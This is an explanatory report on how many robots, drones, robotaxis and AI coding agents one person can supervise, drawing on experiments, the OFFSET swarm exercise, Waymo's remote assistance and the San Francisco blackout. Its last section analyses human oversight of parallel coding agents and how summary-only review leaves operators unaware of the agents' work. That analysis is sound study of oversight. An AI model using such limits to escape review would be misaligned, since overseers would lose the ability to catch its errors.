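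Another approach is to reduce how much help the robots need. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that up to 96 robots improved by pooling records of their own work, without continued corrections from people. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, cutting failures from about 21 per 100 attempts to about two. A supervisor would have far fewer failures to handle but would still have to find them.

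No tool can yet reliably direct the operator to the bad plans in every setting. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, notes that no universal measure reliably predicts whether an automated plan will stay sound once the robots start carrying it out. Ranking plans by progress or uncertainty will find some bad ones, but others will look normal until somebody checks them.

### Adding a second operator

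If one person cannot watch every agent, an obvious remedy is to add another. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. Half of the single operators and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The rest also had eight robots that swept the ground outside for mines. Both members of a pair could command any robot and talk through a chat window.

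| Result after 20 minutes | One operator | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, six robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use, six robots | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, fourteen robots | 28.0 | 30.5 |

The second person raised the total by about two bombs in one task and two or three mines in the other. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the tasks. With only five buildings to search, extra robots did not speed up the work much. Most mines lay near the entrances, and after people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a second person could add when there is plenty of work.

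The clearer benefit of working in pairs was spare attention. With fourteen robots, each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Spare attention would be useful for catching errors, but the experiment did not test this directly. Although the scoring penalised wrongly marked bombs and lost robots, Whetten and colleagues do not compare pairs with single operators on either measure.

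Pairs also found more mines when one member controlled most of the mine-sweeping robots. The correlation was 0.89, but there were only eight pairs, and they chose how to divide the work. Better pairs may have been more likely to divide it this way. There was no such relation for bombs.

The experiment did not measure how much performance operators lose to coordination. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for coordination. The two operators had time to return to robots before the robots' performance fell far. But the 20 per cent was an assumption, and real pairs may lose more or less.

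Whether sharing a fleet is worthwhile depends on how much time the operators lose to coordination. Suppose two operators have seven drones each over the flooded valley. By the corrected queueing formula, a drone that needs help waits 58 seconds on average. If the operators share all fourteen and whoever is free takes the next request, the wait falls to 29 seconds, because one operator is no longer idle while the other has a queue. But if coordination makes each interaction 20 per cent longer, the wait rises to 50 seconds and the help itself takes 12 seconds more, so a drone is out of action for slightly longer than it would be with separate fleets.

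Two people can also divide the work by role. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots during training. One walked among the robots, watched for trouble and reset their workspaces. The other stayed at a remote-control station and took over a robot when alerted by the first person or by software that predicted the need for a takeover. Zhai and colleagues argue that this division reduces task switching and means that only one person needs extensive training in remote control.

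After training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts on four tasks and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as much work as before. These figures do not measure how many of the robots' errors the two people noticed. The person at the controls does not patrol, so catching a fault that the software misses depends mainly on the person on the floor, who has to watch all twelve robots.

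## Commanding a swarm as a group

Alarms and ranked queues help an operator find the next robot that needs attention, but the operator still deals with the robots one by one. A single command to a whole group avoids this. For example, the operator can draw a line around an area of the flooded valley on the map, and the drones divide the area among themselves, so the operator does not have to send each drone its own route. Drawing the line takes no longer for a hundred drones than for ten.

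Commanding drones as a group works only if they can divide the area among themselves, keep clear of each other and solve most of their own problems. Otherwise the operator has to go back to commanding them individually.

### How the work grows with the fleet

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They borrow their notation from computer science, which uses it to describe how much longer a program takes as its input grows:

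- O(1), constant effort: one command covers any number of robots, as when the operator marks an area to search.
- O(n), proportional effort: each robot needs its own share of attention, as when the operator sets routes for robots that work independently. The fan-out equation describes this case.
- O(>n), faster than proportional: the robots depend on each other, as when several drones must attack a target at the same moment.

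Robots that depend on each other make more work for the operator because each correction can create the need for another. If two robots are pushing a box and one corner gets ahead, the operator has to move the other robot to straighten the box, and then the first robot needs attention again.

Suppose an operator spends one minute in every ten commanding the drones as a group, or one minute per drone commanding them separately. If the drones also depend on each other, the operator spends another five seconds on each pair. The table shows the resulting minutes of work in every ten.

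| Drones | One command for the group | Each drone separately | Each drone and every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 35.8 |

The operator could handle ten independent drones but only seven that depend on each other. The figure of five seconds per pair is invented, but as in air traffic control, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. If each pair takes a fixed amount of time, however small, the pairs would eventually take more time than the rest of the work.

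Real missions often mix these cases. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) note in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* that when an operator splits a swarm and commands the parts separately, the effort required is more than constant and possibly more than proportional.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh measured how much work an operator has to do because robots depend on each other. Their measure, coordination demand, is the share of a robot's neglect time (how long the operator can ignore it) that the operator must spend on the robots it works with. If an operator can ignore a drone for nine minutes but must spend three of them steering its partner, coordination demand is one third, and six minutes remain for anything else.

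In one experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box, and did a simple matching task whenever they had time. When they steered the robots by hand, none of them did any of the matching task, so coordination demand was 1, the maximum. Demand fell when they could give the robots points to drive to, but it fell by less when the two robots were different models, probably because they pushed unequally and turned the box.

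In another experiment, 19 people searched a damaged building with three mapping robots that had no cameras and three camera robots that could not map. When each mapping robot automatically followed a camera robot, coordination demand for the camera robots fell and people spent less time on control. They also found slightly more victims, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

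Low coordination demand can also be a sign that the operator is neglecting robots. One participant had low figures because they ignored some of the robots. Another left two camera robots untouched for the whole session.

### Steering without seeing every robot

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator's effort stays the same regardless of the number of robots. The operator draws on a touchscreen how the robots should spread out, and the software sends the same drawing to every robot. The operator then watches the swarm take up that pattern and draws the next one.

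Such simple commands make a swarm less flexible. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers fix a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to get the swarm to do anything else. In one of their experiments, 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information by switching robots between ready-made behaviours. An algorithm written for the task did better than the people in open surroundings, but people who could select a group of robots and change its behaviour did better than the algorithm in cluttered ones.

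Neglect usually hurts performance, but it can help a swarm. A swarm may need time to settle after a command, and an operator who sends the next one too early can delay the result. Kolling and colleagues call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence." In an experiment they describe, people had to choose when to tell a swarm to change formation, and the earliest moment was not always the best.

The same survey describes a search task in which people did about as well when shown only the swarm's average position and direction as when shown the position of every robot. Using only averages makes it easier to command a large swarm over a poor radio link, but it also makes a faulty robot hard to find, because if one robot in a hundred strays 500 metres, the average position moves by only five metres.

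### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last exercise of OFFSET, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams sent swarms of small ground and air robots into towns.

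The robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched for coded tags that stood for people, explosives or intelligence, and some tags could disable a robot that came close. The two people who took turns as operator had both helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week.

The operator worked out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with an icon for each robot. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the operator started each phase with a signal. For anything outside the plan, the operator chose a ready-made tactic, such as surveying a building, and set the details. The software could then pick nearby robots with suitable equipment. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to plays in American football,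 which the quarterback adjusts to the situation. The robots planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could request a replacement.

The table shows the number of robots available in each shift. Where the line-up changed during a shift, the numbers are in chronological order. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of workload estimates.

| Shift | Real robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
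|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 11:00 | 0 | 100 | no data |
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | 0 | 17, 93 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | 93, 0 | 118, 80 | 0.5% |
| 15 Nov, 13:00 | 88 | 30 | no data |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 118, 0, 0, 81 | 0, 30, 125, 30 | 6.1% |
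| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 (two operators) | 140 | 50 | 0% (one operator measured) |

Not all of these robots took part, and in the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, no single operator deployed 100 real robots. On 16 November, when the team wanted to impress visitors, the operator sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. The next day, one operator had more than 100 robots on tasks at once, but they were all simulated. In the shift with 140 real robots, two operators shared the work and deployed 110 robots between them.

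The operators could move many robots with few commands. On 16 November, the opening plan contained eight tactics, each for several robots, and a later tactic was meant for nearly 60 robots. On 17 November, three signals in about a minute sent simulated robots to the west, east and centre of the town. But the operator could be very busy, and once issued 14 tactics within about a minute.

### How hard the operators worked

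To measure workload, the researchers recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these measurements to estimate how much the operator was thinking, listening, speaking and moving. The researchers combined these estimates and a value for visual work into a score out of 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they used an average value for visual work from a model of a different task, in which a person supervised a single aircraft. This left a serious gap, because the score couldn't show when an operator had too much to look at, and Adams and colleagues expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job. Stress probably made the score too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing even when a person is hardly moving.

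Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range. The paper gives this as 3.2 per cent, although it works out at 3.1. Its abstract says the operators crossed the threshold "frequently", which is compatible with the low percentage because there were brief overloads in eight of the twelve measured shifts. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Some periods were much more demanding than the overall figure suggests. While the visitors were watching on 16 November, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range.

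Fleet size does not explain these overloads well. One operator was overloaded in 9.5 per cent of estimates with 26 simulated robots, but in only 0.5 per cent during a much longer shift that began with 93 real robots. The longest overload came on 17 November, when the communication network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots.

The operators' comments help explain this. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots. In one shift, it might have picked real drones when the operator wanted only simulated ones, which could have endangered the safety crew near the launch area. The operator had to select the drones by hand, so the effort again grew with the number of drones. At other times, the operators kept sending commands although the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which one operator described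 as "flying blind."

### What one person did, and with what help

The exercise is good evidence that one well-trained person can direct a large mission when the robots are capable and the team has prepared its tactics. It is weaker evidence that one person can run the whole operation alone. Other people changed batteries, revived disabled drones and watched for danger, and a colleague often told the operator which tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from OFFSET, describes a team that divided the human work into five roles, each about as much as one person could handle. The mission planner did not command the robots directly.

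Adams and colleagues did not test whether the operator would notice one robot doing the wrong thing. The system announced failed tactics aloud, but it might not have warned the operator about a robot that surveyed the wrong building without any trouble. Even obvious problems took effort to sort out. On 16 November, the operator's workload was highest while trying to find out why some drones were stuck and whether returning robots had finished their tasks or been disabled.

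The coded tags also made the robots' job easier because simple software could identify the tags. Adams and colleagues expect that more false identifications could increase the operator's workload.

The researchers believe the results make similar swarms plausible for disaster response and deliveries. In an interview with Oregon State University, Adams calls the work a first step. She notes that the flights took place in military airspace, and that one person can supervise so many robots only if the robots can handle unexpected events themselves.

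### Small fleets underground

Another DARPA competition, the Subterranean Challenge, also allowed only one person to command the robots. Teams had up to an hour to find objects such as backpacks and phones in tunnels, caves and underground buildings. Their robots could explore without constant instructions, but two of the leading research teams used far fewer robots than the team at Fort Campbell.

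The team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory usually aimed to send in four to six ground robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that setting up and launching even four robots took about 60 tasks, and that the number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots. An early software assistant scheduled these tasks but left most of them to the operator. It did not scale well with real robots, which had problems such as loose cables and sensors that would not start.

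A later version automated more of the work and retried failed tasks itself. If the retries failed, the operator had to investigate or order another attempt. The operator could give the whole fleet a goal at once, but a loose cable still needed individual attention.

The University of Colorado's team came third with two wheeled and two legged robots. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, report that the operator intervened only five times in the 60-minute final. The operator also checked the objects the robots reported, but with so few interventions, the work of giving commands probably did not limit the fleet to four robots.

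Teams kept their fleets small partly because of the work of handling failures, but also because they had only 30 minutes and a small crew to prepare their robots. Kaufmann and colleagues needed at least two people to lift one. Losing a robot also mattered more in a small fleet, and the Colorado team had only four. The competition shows that independent robots can still create work for the operator when they break down, but its fleet sizes do not establish the maximum one person can supervise.

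### Noticing one drone in a group

A more recent experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice a single drone. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and people had to report its colour.

Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease than when it stayed the same. An operator may therefore be more likely to miss something just after a large launch, which is also when many of the robots at Fort Campbell got stuck.

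The task was easier than real supervision because people had nothing else to do and knew that a drone would disappear. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often detect a missing drone. The experiment did not include a drone that stayed with the group but did the wrong thing.

Displays can have the same limitation. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide a swarm, marking hazards and freeing trapped robots. Active robots were dark blue, trapped ones yellow and disabled ones light blue. These colours make a breakdown easy to see, but an active robot heading the wrong way would still be dark blue.

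### Commands in ordinary language

Language models could make group command more flexible by turning an operator's request into new behaviour. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) lets people command a swarm by text, voice or direct control, and reports good results from a preliminary evaluation. The system in *Auto-HSI* (2026) writes new code for the robots on request, so the operator is not limited to behaviours that a designer chose in advance. However, one misunderstood sentence can misdirect the whole swarm. *CommandSwarm* (2026) addresses part of this problem by converting commands into structured plans that software checks before use. The check can reject badly formed plans, but it may still pass a plan that the operator did not intend.

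Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested a more complete system in a simulated chemical plant (*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, 2026). Formal rules set the order of tasks, such as rescuing people before putting out a small fire. A language model then proposed the steps for each task, and other software assigned them to robots. One operator supervised 40 robots, which worked through 41 tasks in 11 minutes.

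The operator still performed 140 actions on the interface, one every 4.7 seconds on average. Many of these were checks on what the robots had seen. In a smaller trial with real equipment, three operators supervised eight robots and intervened about 16 times each in ten minutes. Group command reduced the work of steering, but people still had to supply and check information.

In a study with 18 volunteers, the system reduced the average number of interventions from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79. The abstract also claims a 49 per cent drop in "physiological stress", but in the results this figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The paper reports an 11.2 per cent drop in stress based on physical measurements.

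Chen and colleagues also found that without the human checks, the average quality score of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Volunteers with relevant expertise intervened more often than the others (1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3) and got better plans.

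## Operator-to-vehicle ratios in service

The number of vehicles per person in real operations depends mostly on which part of the job the person still does. About 70 operators can assist a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis because the taxis drive themselves. An operator who brings in each drone by hand can handle only one arrival at a time.

### Cargo drones in Ukraine

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system that already carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which makes them harder to jam. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

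The final minutes take the operator's full attention for each drone, which limits how many can arrive together. Suppose the manual part lasts three minutes. If three drones arrive together, the second has to hover for three minutes and the third for six, using up its battery within reach of enemy fire. With six minutes of battery to spare, no more than three can arrive together:

drones arriving together = spare hovering time / manual control time + 1 = 6 / 3 + 1 = 3

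Spacing the take-offs at least three minutes apart would avoid the wait. If a round trip takes 30 minutes and the drones fly home by themselves, one operator could keep ten in use and make 20 deliveries an hour. An eleventh drone would not increase deliveries, because the operator would always be flying one by hand already. To deliver more, the unit would need a second operator or a shorter manual phase.

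These times are invented, and the ministry gives no number of drones per operator. It reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry is promoting the technology, and other changes during the month may have contributed. The figure is also weak evidence of how well operators notice a drone that has gone wrong on the way.

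### The Pentagon's software for mixed fleets

The United States is developing software for fleets that combine different kinds of vehicle. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners launched a $100 million prize competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the orchestrator as technology that turns a commander's intent into commands for machines. The commander could express that intent by voice, text or touch, and the software has to work with any make of vehicle.

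*Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon announced it had advanced the programme. The software is meant to let one operator direct air, land and sea vehicles together, with less work than before. It is still in development, so it does not establish a ratio used in service. Nehme's simulations suggest that mixed fleets may also be harder to supervise than fleets of identical vehicles.

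Aeronautics Group, an Israeli drone maker, says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). However, a manufacturer can choose easy conditions and a well-practised operator for its own demonstration.

### Delivery drones under US rules

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for small drones, Part 107, forbids anyone to pilot more than one at a time without a waiver. Companies that deliver other people's goods beyond the pilot's sight generally fly as air carriers rather than under Part 107, and they need exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board. In both cases the FAA judges a particular company's aircraft and procedures, so a ratio it allows one company does not show how many drones a person can supervise in general.

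A new rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approach with a standard framework for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It was not yet final on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Congress had given the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months after the proposal to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published its proposal on 7 August 2025, so the final rule was due on 7 December 2026. A White House office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July.

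One disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones under certain conditions. There would be exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

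This dispute matters for how many drones one person can supervise. A person supervising one drone might be able to follow the traffic around it, but a person supervising twenty cannot do so for each, so the drones have to detect and avoid other aircraft themselves. That is much easier when the other aircraft broadcast their positions. Drones also have limited time to wait for help because their batteries drain while they hover or circle, whereas a road vehicle can usually stop.

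### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published its staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per operator. The 70 include a specialist team that coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions, so fewer than 70 probably answer routine questions.

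Waymo says that its operators do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so no operator is watching 43 cars. Airline dispatchers, by contrast, follow a flight from start to finish. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a question to an operator, who gives advice that the software can accept or reject. This is roughly the reverse of management by consent, in which a person has the final say over what the machine proposes.

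The number of cars per person therefore depends heavily on what one counts.

| Way of counting | Cars per person |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, per operator on duty | 43 |
| Cars on the move, per operator on duty | about 23 |
| Whole fleet, per operator employed | about 10 |
| Cars that an operator is helping at a given moment | 0 or 1 |

Only the first row comes directly from Waymo's figures. The second uses Waymo's total of four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If cars average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 of them are moving at a typical moment. The third row assumes 40-hour weeks, so keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 employees. The last assumes that operators answer one question at a time. All four rows exclude the staff who talk to passengers or collect stranded cars.

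Experiments such as the one with 12 missiles gave each person a fixed set of vehicles to supervise. The figure of 43 is not comparable with those results because it describes how many staff a company needs to answer questions from its whole fleet.

### How often the cars ask

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on letters to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their operators help the cars.

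Waymo's figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy operators working without pause could supply about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can take up no more than 1.8 minutes of an operator's time. This rules out people secretly driving the cars most of the way, and a commentary in Human Progress draws the same conclusion from the staffing ratio. But the limit allows for either one long question per ride or ten questions of ten seconds each.

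A count of requests would also be an imperfect measure of operators' workload. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. Those requests take little or no operator time, though they still show that the software was uncertain.

*Google's Waymo Tells Congress It Has Never Used Remote Driving* reports that, according to Waymo, operators give guidance within seconds of a request. Companies gave Senator Markey more precise figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and operator. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. Markey's office found averages of between 100 and 300 milliseconds or more at other companies, and a worst case of half a second at May Mobility. The office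 cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote advice. When a stationary car requests guidance, the wait for a free operator and the operator's thinking time probably matter far more than a quarter of a second in transmission.

Some operators can do more than advise. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. At Waymo, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but the company says it has never used this in service on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Controlling a car remotely takes one person's full attention, so a company whose cars often needed it would need many more staff.

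Regulators have sometimes set the ratio. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the requirement. Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, so each company sets its own ratio.

### Why a car that can stop needs fewer people

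If a car needed a person to take over within a second, somebody would have to be watching it already, and the ratio would be close to one to one. A car that can stop safely gives the operator much more time. Several companies told Markey that if a car cannot reach an operator in time, it typically pulls off to the side of the road. A late answer then delays the passengers by a minute but doesn't hurt anyone, and the company can decide how many such delays it will accept.

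Sharing the work among many operators also helps. Suppose requests arrive at random and each operator is busy 70 per cent of the time. If every operator had a separate group of cars, 70 per cent of requests would have to wait. If 70 operators shared all the requests, the standard queueing formula for several servers implies that only about three in a thousand would wait, because all 70 would rarely be busy at once. A large company can therefore have many cars per operator and still answer quickly, which a single operator with 43 cars might not manage.

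But a car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't request help, and no operator is watching. Operators can also give wrong advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous guidance, and his office reasonably took the incident as evidence against that assurance, though one incident can't show how often operators give wrong advice.

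### When hundreds of cars ask at once

The benefit of a shared pool depends on cars needing help at different times. At 70 per cent utilisation, the pool can handle about 43 per cent more work. Suppose each request takes a minute, and a common cause raises the number of requests by half, from 49 to 73.5 a minute. The 70 operators can answer only 70 a minute. After an hour, about 210 cars are waiting, and a new request waits three minutes for an operator. These figures are invented, but Waymo had a surge of this kind in San Francisco.

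On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first lights failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual level. Operators took longer to answer, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

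Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. These stops totalled at least 53 hours. In over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so the operators' backlog did not cause all of them.

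SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, which conflicts with the 829 in the filing and is probably a count of stops, not cars. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with the filing, since 4 per cent of 1,593 is about 64. It also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

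The cars had stopped, as a cautious design requires, but some were blocking other people's way. Stopping is a safe fallback for a single car at the kerb, but a few hundred stopped cars can do harm during a blackout.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests one at a time, as if each car were independent, may not clear such a jam. Sycara and Lewis described this problem for robots that depend on each other.

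In March 2026, Waymo told a hearing of the city's supervisors that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, according to SFCTA. City officials complained that they had waited almost an hour in one case. Waymo apologised but declined to give the ratio of operators to cars in operation, although it had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier. Missy Cummings, who led many of the drone and missile experiments, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, as Insurance Journal reported in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

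Adding enough operators for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo's main technical remedies instead address the cars' requests for help. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

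In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. Fewer checks will shorten the queue in the next blackout, but people will also review fewer of the cars' decisions. As evidence that the cars can do without the checks, Waymo cites the more than 7,000 dark intersections they crossed that Saturday, but some of those crossings may have gone well because an operator confirmed them first.

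## People supervising AI software agents

Companies that make AI coding agents face the same choice as Waymo, because a request for confirmation may catch a mistake but also takes someone's time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a loop in which a language model plans a step, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. A coding agent works this way when it edits files, runs commands and tests its changes. A developer who runs several at once on different parts of a program has much the same job as the operator of several drones.

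### What carries over from vehicles

Coding agents also have neglect times and interaction times. Their requests bunch together, and they can wait unnoticed for an answer. Waiting is usually less dangerous for a coding agent than for a drone or a vehicle, which can run out of battery or block an ambulance. But two agents that change the same file can spoil each other's work, so the operator sometimes has to coordinate them, as with robots pushing the same box.

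The biggest difference is in the interaction time. Giving a drone a new route takes about as long after an hour's flight as after ten minutes, but a coding agent produces more to check the longer it works. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person concentrating reads 20 to 40. It also cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic of about 3,200 words of output per task, which would take an average adult 13 minutes to read.

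Greater autonomy therefore raises fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than working time. Suppose an agent stops when it finishes a task and waits for the operator to check it. Fan-out is then its working time divided by the checking time:

| How the operator checks | Checking time after 1 hour of work | Checking time after 8 hours of work | Fan-out, 1-hour tasks | Fan-out, 8-hour tasks |
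|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a short summary | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 | 96 |
| Spends 1 minute per 6 minutes of the agent's work | 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Reads every line | 5 hours | 40 hours | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The times in the first two rows are invented. The last row assumes that the agent writes code nonstop, five times as fast as the operator reads. Real agents also spend time running tests, so the operator would fall behind more slowly, but an operator who reads everything may still not keep up with even one agent. Reading only summaries could let the operator keep 96 agents at work, with little knowledge of what they did.

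### How many coding agents developers run

In June 2026, Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 developers from their own organisation, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three, and most worked with two to four. The most agents each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who could give small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud.

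Their difficulties were similar to those of drone operators. They forgot what they had told an agent, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer without their knowing. One said that when agents' work overlapped, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other and summarises what each agent has done. It also flags agents that have finished or need help, much like the alarms for robot fleets. In August, 16 developers from the company each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. Half used the tool first. Each project had six tickets, each describing a change to make.

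| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents run at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt able to supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (rated 1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (rated 1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (rated 1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

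The last two differences were not statistically significant. The tool helped people see which agents needed attention but did not make them feel better able to correct the agents.

The figure of 3.25 agents is probably not a limit on attention. In each project, two of the six tickets changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so developers could work on only four at once without conflicts. They may have stopped at three or four agents because there was no more work to hand out, which Olsen and Goodrich called task saturation. Most of the 16 developers were also fairly new to running agents in parallel.

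The study didn't measure whether developers caught the agents' errors. Nobody had to review the code, and the researchers checked only that the changes reported as complete were there. Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. Some developers said that keeping track of the agents by hand had helped them remember the work, and one admitted to thinking less hard when using the tool. A dashboard could therefore help a person keep more agents busy while making them less likely to catch a mistake, though the study can't settle that.

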